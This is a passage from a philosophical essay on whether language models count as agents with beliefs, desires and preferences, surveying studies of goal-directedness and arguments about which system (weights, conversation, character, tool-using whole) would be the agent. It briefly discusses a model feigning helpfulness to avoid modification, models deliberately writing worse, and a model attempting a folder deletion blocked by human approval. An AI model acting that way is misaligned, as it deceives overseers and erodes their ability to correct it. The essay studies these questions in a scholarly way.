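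Everitt and colleagues tested each model's skills separately to measure what it could do. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once and proceeded without taking more measurements, although its output included a note that it probably should. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

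The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The design is still useful. The finding that the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks is also relevant to agency in general, because it suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

A low score is not clear evidence against agency, though, because the test measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may have skipped measurements in pursuit of that other goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to the way people and animals trade their explicit goals against saving energy.

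A high score is ambiguous for a similar reason. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a system with other aims might behave helpfully because that is useful to it. It might, for instance, want to avoid modification. The observer then faces the same problem as with the poker player Alice.

### Arguments for belief, desire and agency

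Philosophers disagree about which of these facts matter. Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* that systems trained by reinforcement can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Such a system affects its own later inputs, and it learns to act as it does because similar past actions did well by a certain standard. Butlin thinks we can reasonably say that the system acts for reasons if it also uses a model of its environment to compare possible futures.

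One objection is that the standard belongs to the designers, because they decided what to reward. But a rat can press a lever in order to eat, even though natural selection gave it its taste for food. A harder case is a network that has stopped learning and no longer receives rewards. Butlin's supporters could compare it to a person who can't form new memories but still uses her skills for the reasons she learned them.

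This argument supports agency more strongly for some language models than for others. While a model is learning to predict existing text, its outputs don't affect its next inputs, so that stage of training doesn't fit Butlin's account well. Reinforcement learning on long tasks fits much better, since each command the model issues changes its later inputs.

Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes systems by how goal-directed and autonomous they are, how directly they affect the world, how far ahead they plan, and whether they can act for reasons, rather than drawing a single line between agents and non-agents. A Go network is highly goal-directed but affects only the game, whereas a language model with tools can affect much more but pursues its goal less reliably. An obvious objection is that such a profile doesn't establish whether a system has credences and utilities.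 Dung's best reply is that people ask whether something is an agent for different purposes, and a yes or no answer would leave out differences that matter to those purposes. Profiles work well for comparing systems, but anyone who applies expected utility theory must still decide whether a system has any credences to put into the formula.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein divide that question into whether language models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act on them. They think the evidence for representations is good. For example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on records of the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. This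 intervention resembles Adams and Dickinson's experiment with rats.

A sceptic can object that a system can represent a board without believing anything about it, just as a map represents a city. Goldstein and Levinstein would agree that belief requires more than representation, so they treat whether models have dispositions to act as a separate question and leave it open. The results on writing quality make it less likely that models are disposed to act on the preferences that forced choices reveal. They are weaker evidence about preferences for completing a task, which the same models might act on more reliably.

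Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog*, concluding that advanced language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They argue that answering a question normally involves knowing something, that knowledge involves belief, and that action involves intention. They don't think the models' mistakes undermine this conclusion, because people make mistakes too.

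The first step is the weak point, because a critic will say that "it answered the question" describes an action, just as "she took the umbrella" does, and so already assumes an agent. Cappelen and Dever can reply that we also start with such descriptions when we study people, and that they are evidence unless someone gives a good reason to withdraw them. If a parrot contradicts itself and nothing it does later reflects what it said, we have such a reason. There is less reason to withdraw the description when a language model says a file is missing and then searches for a backup.

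### Bodies, stakes and borrowed goals

Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argue in *Transforming Agency* (2024) that language models are not autonomous agents because they don't produce or maintain themselves or generate their own norms. A bacterium dies if it stops finding food, but a language model is physically unchanged after giving a thousand wrong answers. People who think agency requires a body take this to show that the bacterium's behaviour serves the bacterium, while the model's behaviour serves its users.

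A defender of artificial agency can accept the difference and deny that decision theory depends on it. Savage's axioms do not involve survival, and a person who gives her life for a cause still has preferences and acts on them. Proponents of the embodied view can reasonably reply that she could form such a preference only because she was already a living creature with needs. But this reply concerns how preferences arise, and they would need a separate argument to rule out systems that acquired something similar by training.

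Fuchs requires that the consequences of an agent's actions matter to it, but doesn't explicitly require a body. Developers could try to meet this condition by, for instance, deleting a program when its account runs out of money. From an observer's point of view, the program would then have something to lose. A critic would repeat the earlier objection to Fuchs's condition, that deletion matters to the program only if it already has preferences.

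Others object that artificial systems aren't agents because people set their goals. Miehling and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy. A system has autonomy about means if it finds its own way to a given goal, and autonomy about ends if it generates goals. Expected utility theory requires only the first, since it takes utilities as given, whatever their source. For example, an employee who books a flight for her manager is still an agent even though the trip wasn't her idea.

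The best response is that the employee has goals of her own and can refuse. Some models also refuse requests, and several produced worse writing when doing well would have funded something harmful. Training probably explains both behaviors, but upbringing also explains many human refusals. If people differ because they can examine their upbringing and reject it, then agency requires the ability to revise one's goals, which excludes most animals as well as most programs.

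### Which thing would be the agent

Each of these arguments needs a system to be about, and a language model offers several candidates.

| Candidate | What its preferences would be |
|---|---|
| The trained weights | Whatever stays the same across prompts |
| One running conversation | Whatever guides the choices in it, including goals the user has set |
| The character portrayed | Whatever suits that character |
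| The whole system with its tools | Whatever the combination pursues, with its stored notes, rules and any human approval |

The weights seem a natural choice for the agent because developers train and name them. But thousands of copies can run on the same weights at once for users with opposite aims. Suppose one copy pays £5 to exchange a morning ticket for an evening one, and another pays £5 to exchange an evening ticket for a morning one. If the weights are a single agent, it has spent £10 and holds the tickets it started with, but if each conversation is an agent, both have given their users what they wanted. Whether the trades were irrational therefore depends on how many agents there are, as it did for the family who shared their money.

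If a model's weights have preferences of their own, these are probably broad ones, such as the ordering of outcomes that stayed nearly constant across writing tasks. Further training can change even these. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The utilities are consistent with saying either that one agent changed its mind or that another agent replaced it.

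Specific beliefs and goals are better attributed to a conversation, because they often appear only in its text. But the text doesn't always determine what they are. Murray Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a model answering questions in a game of Twenty Questions need not have chosen an object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. If the model first writes its choice in private notes, the object is fixed, and the notes then serve some of the functions of a belief.

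The character a model plays can change while its weights stay the same. Mazeika and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make choices while playing various American politicians. The utilities for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Each set of utilities belongs to a character rather than to the weights as a whole. The utilities the model shows when nobody assigns it a role could also belong to a character, the helpful assistant that developers trained it to portray.

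A character might be called an agent because of the state that represents it. An actor's idea of Hamlet moves the actor's arm, even though Hamlet himself doesn't. Similarly, if a network contains a state that represents a character's aims and helps cause the network's outputs, that state could fill the role Lewis gives to desire. The desire would then be physically in the network, even though it guided behaviour only while the model was playing that character.

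When a model uses tools, the boundary drawn around the agent also affects what counts as an option. Suppose a model tries to delete a folder, but the program first asks for approval from a person who always refuses. If the agent is the model alone, it prefers deletion and its environment stops it, whereas if the agent is the whole system, including the person, it considers deletion and decides against it. Both descriptions fit the same events, so either can be used to predict what will happen to the folder, but predicting what would happen without the approval step requires looking at the model separately.
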